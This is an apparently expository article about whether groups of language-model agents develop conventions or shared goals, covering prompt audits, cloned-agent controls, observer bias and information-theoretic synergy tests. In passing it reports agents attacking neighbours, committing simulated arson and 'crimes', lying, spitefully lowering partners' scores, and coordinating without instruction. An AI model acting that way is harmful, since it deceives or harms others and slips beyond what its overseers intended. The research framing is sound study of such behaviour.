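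Each agent arrives with a habit of copying, and the group's agreement follows from it. Ashery and colleagues write that a convention may emerge as an "unintended consequence" of individuals trying to coordinate locally. Drivers, for example, keep to the right to avoid a collision, and none of them needs to care whether the country has a rule about it. Ashery and colleagues also report that some agents accepted a loss to lower their partner's score, which an agent devoted to the group's agreement would be unlikely to do.

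A group might still have an aim that its members know nothing about, so the aim has to show in what the group does. Two forecasts are available. Either the group aims to have one common letter, or each agent aims to match whomever it meets. Replacing a member, usually a good test, doesn't separate them here. Suppose a Llama 3.1 newcomer with an empty memory joins a group that uses M. The chance that it says M in its second round is

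0.508 × 0.990 + 0.492 × 0.951 = 0.97

The first product covers a newcomer that happened to start with M, and the second covers one that started with Q and met an agent using M. The convention survives the change of members only because newcomers copy the members they meet.

The predictions differ if agents know which partners are committed to Q. An agent that wants points says Q to those partners and M to everyone else, while an agent that upholds M for the group's sake says M to everyone, losing 50 points instead of gaining 100 whenever it meets a partner committed to Q. Agents in the published experiments can't make this choice because they never learn whom they are facing.

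For the same reason, the minority experiments measure how strongly a convention resists change but not whether the group defends it. The ordinary agents can only choose a letter, so they can't warn one another or exclude or punish the committed agents. They keep choosing M because their memories are full of successes with M. If the group aimed to keep its convention, we might also expect it to restore the convention after the pressure ended. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, 50 agents repeatedly chose between two opposing views after seeing what all the others had chosen, with no incentive in the prompt. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents that favoured one view on gender classification, the group switched to that view and kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, however,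 a group returned to its original view even after the researchers had added and removed 225 stubborn agents.

That return looks like a group correcting itself, but a formula for a single agent accounts for both results:

probability of choosing the first view = ½(1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)])

Here *m* is the balance of opinion, from −1 (everybody holds the second view) to 1 (everybody holds the first), *h* is the agent's own leaning, *β* is how strongly it tends to follow the majority, and tanh is a function that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose *β* = 2 and the group has been pushed away from the first view to *m* = −0.9. If the agents lean only slightly towards the first view (*h* = 0.1), each chooses it with a probability of about 4 per cent, and the group stays near the second view. If they lean strongly towards it (*h* = 1), the probability is about 60 per cent, and the group drifts back. Neither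 outcome requires any agent, or the group, to act for the sake of the first view.

Bin Tareaf did give agents a way to enforce a norm, in a different game. Four agents received 20 points each per round and chose how much to put into a common pot that benefited everyone. In one version, they could also pay one point to take three from another agent. This option raises contributions in human groups, but here final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. They tended to fall further in models whose agents spent more on punishment.

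## How much comes from the prompts, the software and the observer?

The naming game is easy to judge because its designers measured what one agent does alone. Most simulated societies lack that measurement. When their agents seem to share a goal, the goal may have come from the prompt, the software may have left them little else to do, or the observer may be reading a purpose into the transcript.

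### What the prompts already contain

*The PIMMUR Principles* reports an audit of 576 studies against six requirements for a simulated society (the name comes from their initials). The audit was meant to find out whether agents can stand in for people, so only some of the requirements are relevant to whether a group has a goal of its own.

| Requirement | What a study must do | What a failure means for a claimed group goal |
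|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give agents different backgrounds, personalities or roles | Agents may agree because they are identical |
| Interaction | Let one agent's output reach another | There is no group |
| Memory | Let agents carry information from round to round | No aim can last |
| Minimal control | Leave out instructions that produce the reported behaviour | The aim may be the designer's |
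| Unawareness | Keep agents from recognising the experiment | Agents may be acting out a textbook result |
| Realism | Compare the outcome with data on people | Nothing, if the claim is about AI |

In the September 2026 version of the audit, 91.1 per cent of the studies failed at least one of the six requirements. The failure rate would be about that high even if studies met each requirement two-thirds of the time, independently of the others, because only (2/3)⁶ of them, or about 9 per cent, would meet all six.

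Unawareness and minimal control matter most for finding where a goal comes from. To test unawareness, the auditors gave six language models the original instructions and asked which experiment the instructions came from. The models recognised it in 65.2 per cent of cases. To test minimal control, the auditors had six models read each study's prompts alongside its stated aim and look for anything that could steer agents towards that aim. By this test, 50.6 per cent of the prompts constrained the outcome.

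Neither figure shows that the prompts produced the behaviour. The auditors acknowledge that the most accurate method would be to delete the suspicious sentence and see whether the study still runs, which is not feasible for 576 studies. In their recognition test, they also give the model a hint by asking whether the instructions replicate a social experiment, a question that agents in a simulated fishing season don't get. According to the audit's January 2026 version, all five models tested could name the experiments behind GovSim's fishing lake and Masumori and Ikegami's foraging world. GPT-4o was one of the five, yet groups of GPT-4o agents made GovSim's resource last in only eight of 15 runs. Bin Tareaf likewise found that recognising an experiment did not predict how a model behaved in it.

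Only ten of the 576 studies are open-ended societies, the category closest to the towns and platforms described so far. Among these, 37.5 per cent met minimal control, 87.5 per cent met unawareness and none met realism. The auditors leave out studies with missing information, and the percentages fit three and seven studies out of eight, so one more study could shift them considerably. The contrast between control and unawareness still makes sense, because a town where agents can do almost anything doesn't look like a famous experiment but needs long personas and many rules, any of which can contain a goal.

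### Taking the sentence out

The auditors did change the prompts and rerun the simulations for five experiments. In one, based on *From Skepticism to Acceptance* by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), 30 agents discuss a false news story given to two of them at the start. Each agent talks to three others per round for 20 rounds. The original prompt included the sentence "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency." With that sentence, 56 per cent of the agents (about 17) believed the story at the end, and without it 33 per cent (about ten) did.

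Agents told to be biased repeated that instruction in their reasoning, while agents without it more often asked for independent verification. The instruction accounts for about two-fifths of the belief that the original design produced. A third of the agents without it still came to believe the story.

The auditors also repeated a test of social balance from Cisneros-Velarde's *Large Language Models Can Achieve Social Balance* (2024). The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 that relationships among three people tend towards certain patterns, such as two friends disliking the same person. In the original test, each prompt stated who liked whom and asked whether the agent's new opinion would be positive or negative. In the new version, three agents with different personalities had to work out the relationships from conversation. The January version of the audit reports that the share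 of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent. Agents in the original test often cited Heider's theory by name in their reasoning, so some of the balance came from their existing knowledge of the theory.

The balance did not all come from the prompts, the software and the observer. Three agents hold six opinions of one another, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations of like and dislike. Only five of these are balanced: everyone likes everyone, everyone dislikes everyone, or two friends are at odds with the third agent, which can happen in three ways. Opinions set by coin tosses would be balanced about 8 per cent of the time, so 34.4 per cent is well above chance. But this may not reflect any tendency towards balance, since agents that simply like everybody also produce a balanced group.

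One result held when the prompt changed. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, 2023), agents joined a network one at a time and chose friends from a list showing how many friends each member had. A few agents became far better connected than the rest. The auditors hid these numbers and had each newcomer chat with every existing member before choosing, and the same pattern appeared in networks of 300 agents.

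These experiments are few, and the models that the auditors name date from 2023 and 2024, so newer agents might react differently to the same sentences. The experiments show that the effect of an instruction suspected of causing a group behaviour has to be measured case by case, because a single sentence can produce much of the reported behaviour, but the behaviour can also persist after the cue is removed.

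### What the software allows

Deleting a sentence from a prompt leaves the rest of the scaffolding in place. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that conversation changes only the text a model receives, not its parameters, the numbers fixed in training. An agent moved to a new setting may therefore lose any habits it acquired in the old one, unless the software carries over the relevant text.

Memory software can therefore affect whether agents appear to pursue a collective goal. If ten agents in Smallville agreed to clean a park, the agreement would exist only as entries in their ten memory files, and each agent would act on it only when the scoring formula ranked its entry near the top. A designer could make the agents drop the project by giving less weight to importance and more to recency, without changing any persona. Conversely, software that put the same plan into every prompt every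 morning would make the agents look determined, even if they had done little to keep the plan going.

The available tools determine which actions agents can take and which of those an observer can count. Arson occurred in Emergence World only because the agents had an arson tool. Without the town hall, the same agents might have agreed on the same rules in conversation, leaving no legislation to count.

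Platform templates influence many agents at once. After an edit to Moltbook's checklist, agents could change their behaviour together without responding to one another. To someone reading the feed, this can look like a collective decision.

### Agreement without contact

Copies of one model have a similar effect, since each copy brings the same habits to the same situation. Suppose ten copies each choose a day for a clean-up, and each of them, when asked alone, picks Saturday 90 per cent of the time and Sunday otherwise. If *p*ₖ is the share of solitary answers that go to option *k*, two agents that never communicate will match with probability

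Σ *p*ₖ² = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If ten agents each independently pick Saturday 90 per cent of the time, all ten will pick it in about 35 per cent of cases (0.9¹⁰). An observer who found them in the park on the same day might suppose that they had arranged it. Agreement is evidence of contact only when it exceeds the level that solitary agents reach.

How well agents cooperate once they meet also depends partly on how similar their models are, which is fixed beforehand. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models, which is every possible pairing if each model is also paired with itself. Pairs with more similar internal representations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) tended to cooperate better, but together they produced less that was new.

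*Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* offers similar evidence. It compares 985 games of Dungeons & Dragons played by people with language models' replays of seven of them, which used the same characters and opening scenes. The models' groups were more cohesive and less creative than the human ones, and simple persona prompts did not eliminate these differences. Seven games is a small sample. The researchers measured cohesion from the text of the games, so players that write alike could score highly without working together any better.

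The choice of model also affects cooperation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) ran the same cooperation experiment on different models and found different levels of cooperation, with less variation than among human players. A group may therefore cooperate only because its designers picked a cooperative model.

### The same agents, alone

Researchers can separate the effects of similarity from those of interaction by running the same agents without letting them communicate. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) did this in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, using groups of eight copies of the model Qwen3-122B that had to divide a budget. The copies were identical except that each received one of two private briefs.

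Some groups held 30 rounds of conversation, in which agents talked only to members of their own half of the group. In other groups each agent worked through the 30 rounds by itself, with the same brief and the same number of calls to the model, but no partner. Agents in a third set received the brief and did nothing further. All of them answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, at the beginning and the end. Zheng and colleagues measured how far each agent's answers had moved:

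drift = Σ |score after − score before|, summed over five personality traits

The experiment used two budgets, one for community grants and one for retraining and automation at work. The table gives the average drift.

| Between the two questionnaires, agents | Community grants | Workplace budget |
|---|---|---|
| did nothing further | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| worked alone | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| talked to others | 1.680 | 1.625 |

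Talking raised drift by about 0.9 compared with doing nothing, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.0008 and 0.0039). But working alone produced about three-quarters of that increase. The gap between talking and working alone was 0.23 for one budget and 0.20 for the other, which chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.14 and 0.39). A researcher who compared only the top and bottom rows would have credited conversation with a change that mostly occurs when agents work alone, as their own text accumulates in their context.

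Even the agents in the top row drifted, because the software sampled their answers with some randomness. When Zheng and colleagues gave the questionnaire again with the randomness switched off, these agents' answers did not change, and the difference between agents that talked and agents that did nothing remained.

Conversation did make one difference. Every five rounds, the researchers asked agents to state their beliefs about the budget. In groups that talked, the wording grew more alike within each half of the group than between the halves, which did not happen among agents that worked alone. By the pattern check, the talking groups did something that isolated copies would not have done, though the pattern was in how they talked about a budget.

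Memory software might have caused some of the drift. To test this, Zheng and colleagues switched off the module that turned conversations into structured notes and gave the agents verbatim excerpts instead. Agents that talked still drifted more than agents that had neither briefs nor conversation, and the difference was larger than with the module on. This result is only suggestive because each group had three runs. Six runs can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways, so even the most lopsided result has a *p* value of 2/20, or 0.10.

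A simulated town could use the same control. Each of its ten agents would live through the same days alone in a copy of the town, with the same prompt, tools, energy and number of model calls. If eight of the ten still cleaned the park, individual behavior would be enough to explain the clean park in the shared town. This control would be much harder to arrange on Moltbook, because the prompts belong to the agents' owners.

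Interaction also reduces how much each agent counts as evidence. If the members of a group of *n* agents have answers that correlate by ρ, then the group is worth fewer independent observations than *n*, by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1)ρ

In the most strongly correlated of Zheng and colleagues' conditions, ρ was 0.129, so the factor for eight agents was about 1.9. Those eight agents provided roughly as much information as four independent ones. Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each interacting population as one observation. By that rule, a published run of an Emergence World town is a sample of one, however many residents it has.

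### What the observer adds

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed. They asked 34 of them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people, and told stories of quarrels, pursuit and escape.

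The students were partly right to see a purpose in the way the large triangle bore down on the small one, but it was the purpose of Heider and Simmel, who had planned every movement in the film. Someone who sees a campaign in a simulated town may likewise have noticed a real purpose but attributed it to the wrong source.

Language strengthens the impression. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, described in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) how people confided in the program, which largely turned their own sentences into questions. Language-model agents give an observer much more material to interpret, because they write about their plans in fluent prose and often say "we".

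Observers then choose which transcripts to show. If one in 100,000 of Moltbook's 4 million posts read like a political programme by chance, there would be about 40 alarming posts to screenshot, even if no two of the accounts had ever interacted. Some of the best-known Moltbook examples also involved human operators. Choosing examples by a rule fixed beforehand is an easy remedy. Zheng and colleagues illustrated their results with the run closest to the average and, within it, the agent closest to that run's average. This agent had come to describe the money for employee support as a "Human Readiness Shield". Out of context the phrase could pass for a movement's slogan, but readers know from the rule that it came from an agent whose drift was ordinary.

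Labels can shape how people interpret behaviour before they look at the evidence. Heider and Simmel told a second group of students to treat the shapes as persons and then asked what kind of person the large triangle was, so the students could not answer that it was just a triangle. Nearly all described it as some sort of bully. Project Sid counted an agent as an indirect "convert" if it mentioned pasta, and Emergence World counts each successful use of one of three tools as a "crime". Both measures are clear as the researchers define them, but a reader who remembers only the label will wonder what the town believed or why it turned violent. Labels can also affect the agents. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour far less often when Masumori and Ikegami's prompt called the world a simulation game.

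Many researchers now let language models do the first reading, or all of it. The reliability of these judges depends on what they are asked. To select papers for *The PIMMUR Principles*, the auditors had three models vote on whether each one fitted the topic. On a sample of 100 papers, the models' majority agreed with the human reviewers' decision on 97. Since the two would have agreed on 67.3 per cent by chance, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, is

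κ = (0.97 − 0.673) / (1 − 0.673) = 0.91

The two human reviewers, before they discussed their differences, had agreed with each other at 0.87.

Deciding whether a prompt steers its agents is harder. In the January version, five models judged on average that 65.3 per cent of prompts steered their agents, whereas the human annotators found steering in 16 of the 34 studies they could evaluate, or 47 per cent. The models often counted personality traits as steering, but the human annotators considered them a legitimate way of making agents differ. For the September figure, the auditors also told the models what each study was looking for, which may have made them more likely to find hints of it.

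Even the same research group can change its verdict. The pilot passed Smallville on realism, but no open-ended society passes in the September results, even though that category's examples include a Smallville town. The results probably differ because the auditors tightened and automated their coding in between.

Using a language model to search for lies in Emergence World was safer than using one to detect a shared purpose, because Akkil and colleagues could check the suspected lies against the town's ledger. No comparable record shows whether a whole town shares a purpose. The closest substitute is to observe what the town does when its circumstances change.

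### Do these explanations go too far?

Much of the audit's criticism applies to studies that present agents as substitutes for people. The auditors explicitly exempt studies of whether a particular collective of machines shows a particular behaviour. In the January version, they wrote that they were not proposing a rigid, universal checklist.

Some of the failures the audit identifies count as findings when the question is about AI. If agents recognise a shared lake as a textbook dilemma and limit their catches for that reason, the same knowledge would presumably guide them in a real fishery. Their restraint would be genuine group behaviour and worth knowing about, but the idea would have come from training rather than from the group itself.

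Ferrarotti and colleagues reply more generally by proposing to study groups of language-model agents as many psychologists now study people. Psychologists long argued over whether behaviour comes mainly from character or from the situation, and the interactionist approach looks at how the two combine. For the agents, the tendencies acquired in training take the place of character, and prompts, tools and other agents make up the situation. On this view, the prompts and the software belong in any explanation of what a group does. Removing them would not reveal what the agents want underneath, because a model that receives no text does nothing.

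How much of the agents' behaviour comes from their surroundings may depend on the model. In Emergence World, Grok broke the rules far less often in the mixed town than among copies of itself, while Gemini's rate fell by only about 20 per cent, though the agents' roles may explain part of the difference. Ferrarotti and colleagues see an advantage in studying agents rather than people, because an experimenter can replay a conversation between agents, alter one message and watch what changes. This directly tests what a prompt or a neighbour contributed.

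The interactionist reply works against anyone who dismisses a behaviour as fake because a prompt helped to cause it, but it gives less support to the claim that a goal emerged. A designer's sentence and another agent's proposal are both part of the situation, yet an aim that comes from the designer's sentence is seeded, while one that grows out of the agents' proposals may not be. Isabella's party in Smallville depended on context throughout, but its aim was seeded by a line that Park and colleagues had written.

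Prompts, software and observers do not account for every case. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes how groups of agents that OpenAI had deployed on unrelated tasks in 2026 coordinated although nobody had told them to. The investigators warn that they may have overstated the extent of the coordination.

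## Has any group of agents passed a formal test?

Groups of language-model agents have passed a formal test for being more than a collection of individuals, but nobody appears to have published a formal test of whether such a group pursues a goal of its own. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ran the main test on 600 groups of ten agents that played a guessing game. The test uses information theory, the mathematics of how much knowing one thing helps predict another, to look for a property called synergy.

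### Two coins

If we flip two fair coins, the exclusive-or of the two flips is true when they land differently and false when they match. If we see only one coin, the chance that they differ is still one half, but if we see both, we know the answer.

The mutual information I(A; B) is the average amount of uncertainty about B that disappears once we know A. Settling a fair yes-or-no question takes one bit, so for the coins

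I(coin 1; answer) = 0

I(coin 2; answer) = 0

I(both coins; answer) = 1

Synergy is information that several sources provide together and none provides alone. Redundancy is information that each source provides alone, as when two agents post the same weather report. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome. By this standard, a behaviour can be emergent even if a designer wrote its aim into every prompt.

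When the sources overlap, the amount of synergy depends on the definition. Suppose the question is whether both coins landed heads. Seeing one coin provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer on average, because tails would mean the answer is no. Seeing both provides 0.81 bits. A common rule treats the smaller of the two single-coin amounts as redundant, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas work through another definition, which counts only what someone could reveal about the answer without revealing anything about either coin on its own, and get 0.31 bits.

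### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's game, each of ten agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose the target is 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, and if all ten guess 6, it is 60. Agents that always make the same guess can alternate between these totals indefinitely, but a group in which five guess 5 and five guess 6 wins. Copies of one model therefore have to act differently from one another, whereas in the naming game they had to act alike. Randomness helps them differ. In preliminary games, raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about half. Each extra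 group member lowered the odds by about 8 per cent.

To look for synergy, Riedl compares how well the group's state predicts its own future with what the members predict separately. Let *V*ₜ be the group's error in round *t*, which is the total minus the target, and let *X*ₖ be the distance of agent *k*'s guess in that round from an equal tenth of the target. After sorting all these values into "high" and "low", Riedl computes

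score = I(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ I(*X*ₖ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

where the sum runs over all the agents. A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the members' guesses do when we add up what each predicts by itself.

Two simpler cases show how the score behaves. Suppose two agents each hold up a red or a blue card, and the group's state is whether the cards match. Each agent's colours look random, but the cards match in every second round. The group's state then gives one bit of information about its next state, enough to predict it perfectly, while neither card alone helps predict it, so the score is 1. Now suppose both agents always show the same colour, alternating between red and blue, and the group's state is that colour. The group's state again gives one bit, but so does each card, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. Ten agents doing the same would score −9, although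 they are perfectly coordinated. Riedl and Rosas therefore warn that a negative score is not evidence against coordination.

Short games also produce patterns by chance, so Riedl compares each score with scores from shuffled data. One control shuffles the guesses among the agents within each round. Each round's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role, so a drop in the score suggests that it mattered which agent made which guess.

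The other control disrupts the order of events. In the main text, Riedl describes shifting the columns in time, which preserves each agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. The appendix instead describes moving short blocks of rounds for all the agents at once. Moving the blocks also destroys any rhythm that the agents pick up from their shared feedback, so a group can beat this control even if its members don't adapt to one another. Riedl therefore also removed steady trends from the data and compared the groups with simulated players that halve the remaining range each time.

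### Three prompts

The main experiment ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents on each of three prompts. The first, plain prompt explained the game and advised agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The second gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might guess and how to complement them.

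Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, but the groups' behaviour did. The table gives *p* values, except in the middle row.

| | Plain | Personas | Personas, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group score exceeds that of shuffled data | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses help predict the group's next error | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

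Signs of synergy appeared under all three prompts but were weakest under the last one. The bottom row shows the opposite pattern, as the guesses of any three members typically helped predict whether the next total would be too high or too low only in groups whose agents thought about one another. Riedl describes these groups as stably aligned with the target and the others as failing to settle.

Little of this alignment was specific to groups of three. Riedl measured how much a triplet's guesses predicted beyond those of its best pair, and found almost no gain in either condition with personas. The plain groups showed a small gain (*p* = 0.026), which Riedl attributes to passing oscillations. Riedl's explanation for the stable groups is that each agent adjusts to the same feedback, so the members' guesses carry overlapping information. The groups that looked most like teams therefore showed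 more redundancy than synergy.

Riedl argues that good groups need both synergy and redundancy. Neither alone predicted success, but the combination did (*p* = 0.014). The evidence that thinking about others improved performance by increasing synergy was borderline (*p* = 0.053).

Agents also took on lasting roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others. This happened more often with personas, and most often when agents also thought about one another. Which personas a group received made no detectable difference.

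Among the other models, groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents succeeded in 60 to 75 per cent of games, depending on the prompt, while groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B model never did better than 14 per cent. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles. An agent told that 8 was too low and 9 too high would reread the instructions looking for a mistake, without accounting for the other agents changing their guesses too. Riedl had to add a line telling these agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

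### How can 3.5 per cent be strong evidence?

Riedl compared each GPT-4.1 group's score with its own shuffled data. About 21 of the 600 groups (about 3.5 per cent) were significant at the 0.05 level, fewer than the 30 expected by chance. Yet the test that pooled all the groups gave a *p* value below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both results can be true because the pooled test, Fisher's method, uses every *p* value and not only the small ones. It computes

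−2 Σ ln *p*

For 600 groups with no effect, this sum should be about 1,200, with a standard deviation of 49. If every group had a *p* value of 0.25, no single group would be significant, but the sum would be 2 × 600 × 1.386 = 1,664, which would occur by chance less than once in 10¹⁶ tries. A small effect in most groups adds up, much as ten flips each of 600 coins that land heads 60 per cent of the time would reveal a bias that ten flips of one coin could not reliably show.

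Results in the appendix suggest that something like this happened. With steady trends removed, the typical group scored 0.073 bits above its shuffled data, and the middle half of the groups ranged from 0.041 below to 0.168 above. The games were also short, with about 23 per cent ending before the tenth round, which leaves little data for judging any one group.

A positive corrected score means only that a group scored higher than its shuffled version, so the group's own score may still be negative. The highest corrected score is 4.88, but with values sorted into two bins, the original score can't exceed about 1 bit. The shuffled data for that group must therefore have scored about −3.9 or less.

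The pooled test is good evidence that GPT-4.1 groups differ on average from shuffled ones. It depends on the quality of the shuffling, however, because a small mismatch between the shuffled data and real games without coordination would also add up over 600 groups. Results for other models show that the number of individually significant groups is weak evidence on its own. Among the Llama 8B groups, 3.3 per cent were significant, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the pooled *p* value was 1. The pooled value for Gemini was 0.66, although Riedl describes the evidence from the stronger models as strong on both measures of synergy.

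The choice of comparison also affects the other measure, which looks for synergy between pairs of agents. When Riedl sorted guesses into three bins instead of two and removed steady trends, the plain groups showed synergy (*p* = 0.0004) and the groups told to think about others did not (*p* = 0.991). When the comparison was with the simulated range-halving players, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy (*p* = 0.025, versus 0.999 for the plain groups). Riedl prefers the second comparison because it removes what agents would do by following the feedback independently. If that is right, much of the apparent synergy under the plain prompt came from the shared feedback, and only the instruction to think about others produced coordination.

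The individual results matter more than the pooled one for a claim about one particular group. Saying that a certain simulated town acted as a unit is comparable to making that claim about a single game in this experiment, and most of the games were unremarkable on their own.

### Structure without an aim

The groups pass the pattern check narrowly. Their members affect one another only through the feedback, so a proper control would give a language-model agent recorded feedback from another group's game, which would not depend on the agent's guesses. The simulated players serve a similar purpose, but they follow a fixed rule, so they don't show what GPT-4.1 would do with that feedback.

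Riedl gave the agents their goal in every prompt, with the sentence "Your goal is to help your group sum to the mystery number." In the third prompt, Riedl also suggests that others may be guessing higher or lower and tells the agent to complement them, so even the idea of dividing up the roles came from Riedl. The agents themselves worked out only who would guess high and who would guess low.

Riedl's score compares predictions from the group's state with predictions from the members' states. It does not test the group-level prediction in the four checks, which compares one group aim with the members' separate aims. Two fair coins have a full bit of synergy about whether they differ, even though coins have no aims. Conversely, ten people pushing a stalled car in the same direction share an aim, but their movements are largely redundant. Riedl also notes that higher-order structure arises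 in simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition. In the guessing game, group and individual aims would be hard to separate anyway, because each agent is instructed to help the group.

Groups adjust whenever they miss the target, but this may not be collective correction, because an agent that lowers its guess after "too high" is following the advice in its prompt. If the target is 55 and an experimenter fixes one agent's guess at 20, the other nine would have to bring their combined guesses down to 35. They could do so by responding individually to the feedback, without knowing that one guess was fixed.

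### Does a consensus belong to the group?

Another formal test concerns agreement. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, asks whether agents that converge on an opinion have influenced one another or have merely returned to what their model already believed. The method is to start the same group several times with different average opinions and see where it ends up. In a simplified form of Yang's equation,

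final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × the model's own answer

A group averages its members' starting opinions if κ is 0 and reaches the model's answer wherever it starts if κ is 1. When groups of Qwen agents discussed what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, they ended near 71% whether they started at 15% or 90%. DeepSeek agents ended near their starting average.

In Yang's opinion tests, groups of agents from all four models closely averaged their members' opinions on debatable topics such as remote work. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Gemini groups still averaged, but Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended about 46 points lower than averaging would predict, on a scale of 0 to 100. An observer who saw only the Claude agents' final agreement might have thought that discussion had corrected their mistake, although the model would have rejected the claim without any discussion.

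Yang also forecast which groups would reach agreement by measuring how far an agent shifted its opinion after reading the written opinions of a group that disagreed with it. Claude and GPT-5.5 agents shifted, and their groups converged in six-agent discussions. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents barely shifted, and their groups stayed divided. Across 16 models, the more a model's agents shifted, the less its groups disagreed at the end (correlation −0.70, *p* = 0.008).

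This forecast used the members' individual tendencies and worked without assuming that any group wanted consensus. But the tendencies had to come from a realistic situation. When Yang instead measured how far an agent moved towards one neighbour's numerical opinion, DeepSeek appeared to be the most easily influenced of the five models, and the forecast put the groups in the wrong order. A weak forecast of the members' behaviour would make assuming a group goal look more useful than it is.

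### A test for a simulated town

No published study seems to have applied the synergy test or the causal-abstraction criterion to a simulated town, a simulated economy, or an agent-only platform. Jørgensen and colleagues tried their criterion on equations that represent voters. They suggest it could be used on language-model agents, for example to check whether AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other in a debate have begun to pursue a common goal.

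The synergy test would be difficult to apply to a simulated town, because agents there mostly produce text, whereas agents in the guessing game produce numbers. Ferrarotti and colleagues, who recommend information theory for studying such groups, list the problems of representing text, estimating information in many dimensions, and handling long conversations among many agents. An experimenter could reduce each agent's behaviour to whether it is in the park, but ten agents would then have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and two days divided into 15-minute periods provide only 192 observations. Measuring pairs of agents is feasible but would show only structure, whereas a test for a collective goal has to compare forecasts of what the town will do.

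In a simulated town with a littered park, the ten residents' candidate goal might be to keep the park clean, measured by fewer than five bottles on the grass at nine each morning. Before the simulation starts, the experimenter would write down the goal, the measure and how long the residents have to react to a setback. Riedl and Rosas similarly ask researchers to justify their choice of parts, target and timescale, and to try at least one alternative.

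The experimenter would also need the control from Zheng and colleagues' budget experiment, in which each agent works alone. In a second version, each agent also receives messages recorded in an earlier run, so it can react to others but not influence them. This version takes account of Yang's finding that agents behave differently in front of a group.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a different comparison, between a group and the best single agent that uses the same total computing budget:

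Γ = group's performance / single agent's performance

A Γ above 1 would show that working together adds something beyond the extra computation. This is a good test of whether a team is worth building, but a group can pursue a goal inefficiently. In Riedl's game, a single player choosing the total directly could find any target from 0 to 500 within nine guesses by halving the range each time, so the groups' Γ would probably be well below 1.

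The whole experiment would have to run several times, because each town is one observation. With four disturbed and four undisturbed towns, the smallest possible *p* value, found by counting divisions as for Zheng and colleagues' six runs, is 2/70, or 0.03. With five of each it is 2/252, or 0.008, which leaves some room for testing more than one disturbance.

The experimenter should choose disturbances after which agents pursuing a group aim would be expected to act differently from agents pursuing only their separate aims. The experimenter could remove the agent that first proposed the clean-up, or let a shop offer every resident credits for working on Saturday. Some changes should be irrelevant to the park, such as repainting the café, because a group that abandons its clean-up after such a change is probably not pursuing it very firmly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of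 Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) follows this plan for a single agent navigating a grid. The agent's performance changed with the difficulty of the task and held up when irrelevant features changed, though cues that merely resembled goals could distract it.

Suppose the experimenter removes the proposer in ten towns. The forecast from a group aim gives an 80 per cent chance that the park will still be clean on Sunday, and the forecast from the members' separate aims gives 30 per cent. If seven of the ten parks are clean, the evidence favours the group aim by a factor of

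(0.8/0.3)⁷ × (0.2/0.7)³ ≈ 22

If only four are clean, the same calculation favours separate aims over the group goal by a factor of about 36. Someone who doubts the group goal should make the forecast from separate aims.

If a town passed, researchers would still need one more set of runs to find out where the goal came from. In these runs, nothing in the personas, rules or tools would favour a clean park. If the residents still took up the project together, and rarely did so when alone, the goal would have come from their interaction.
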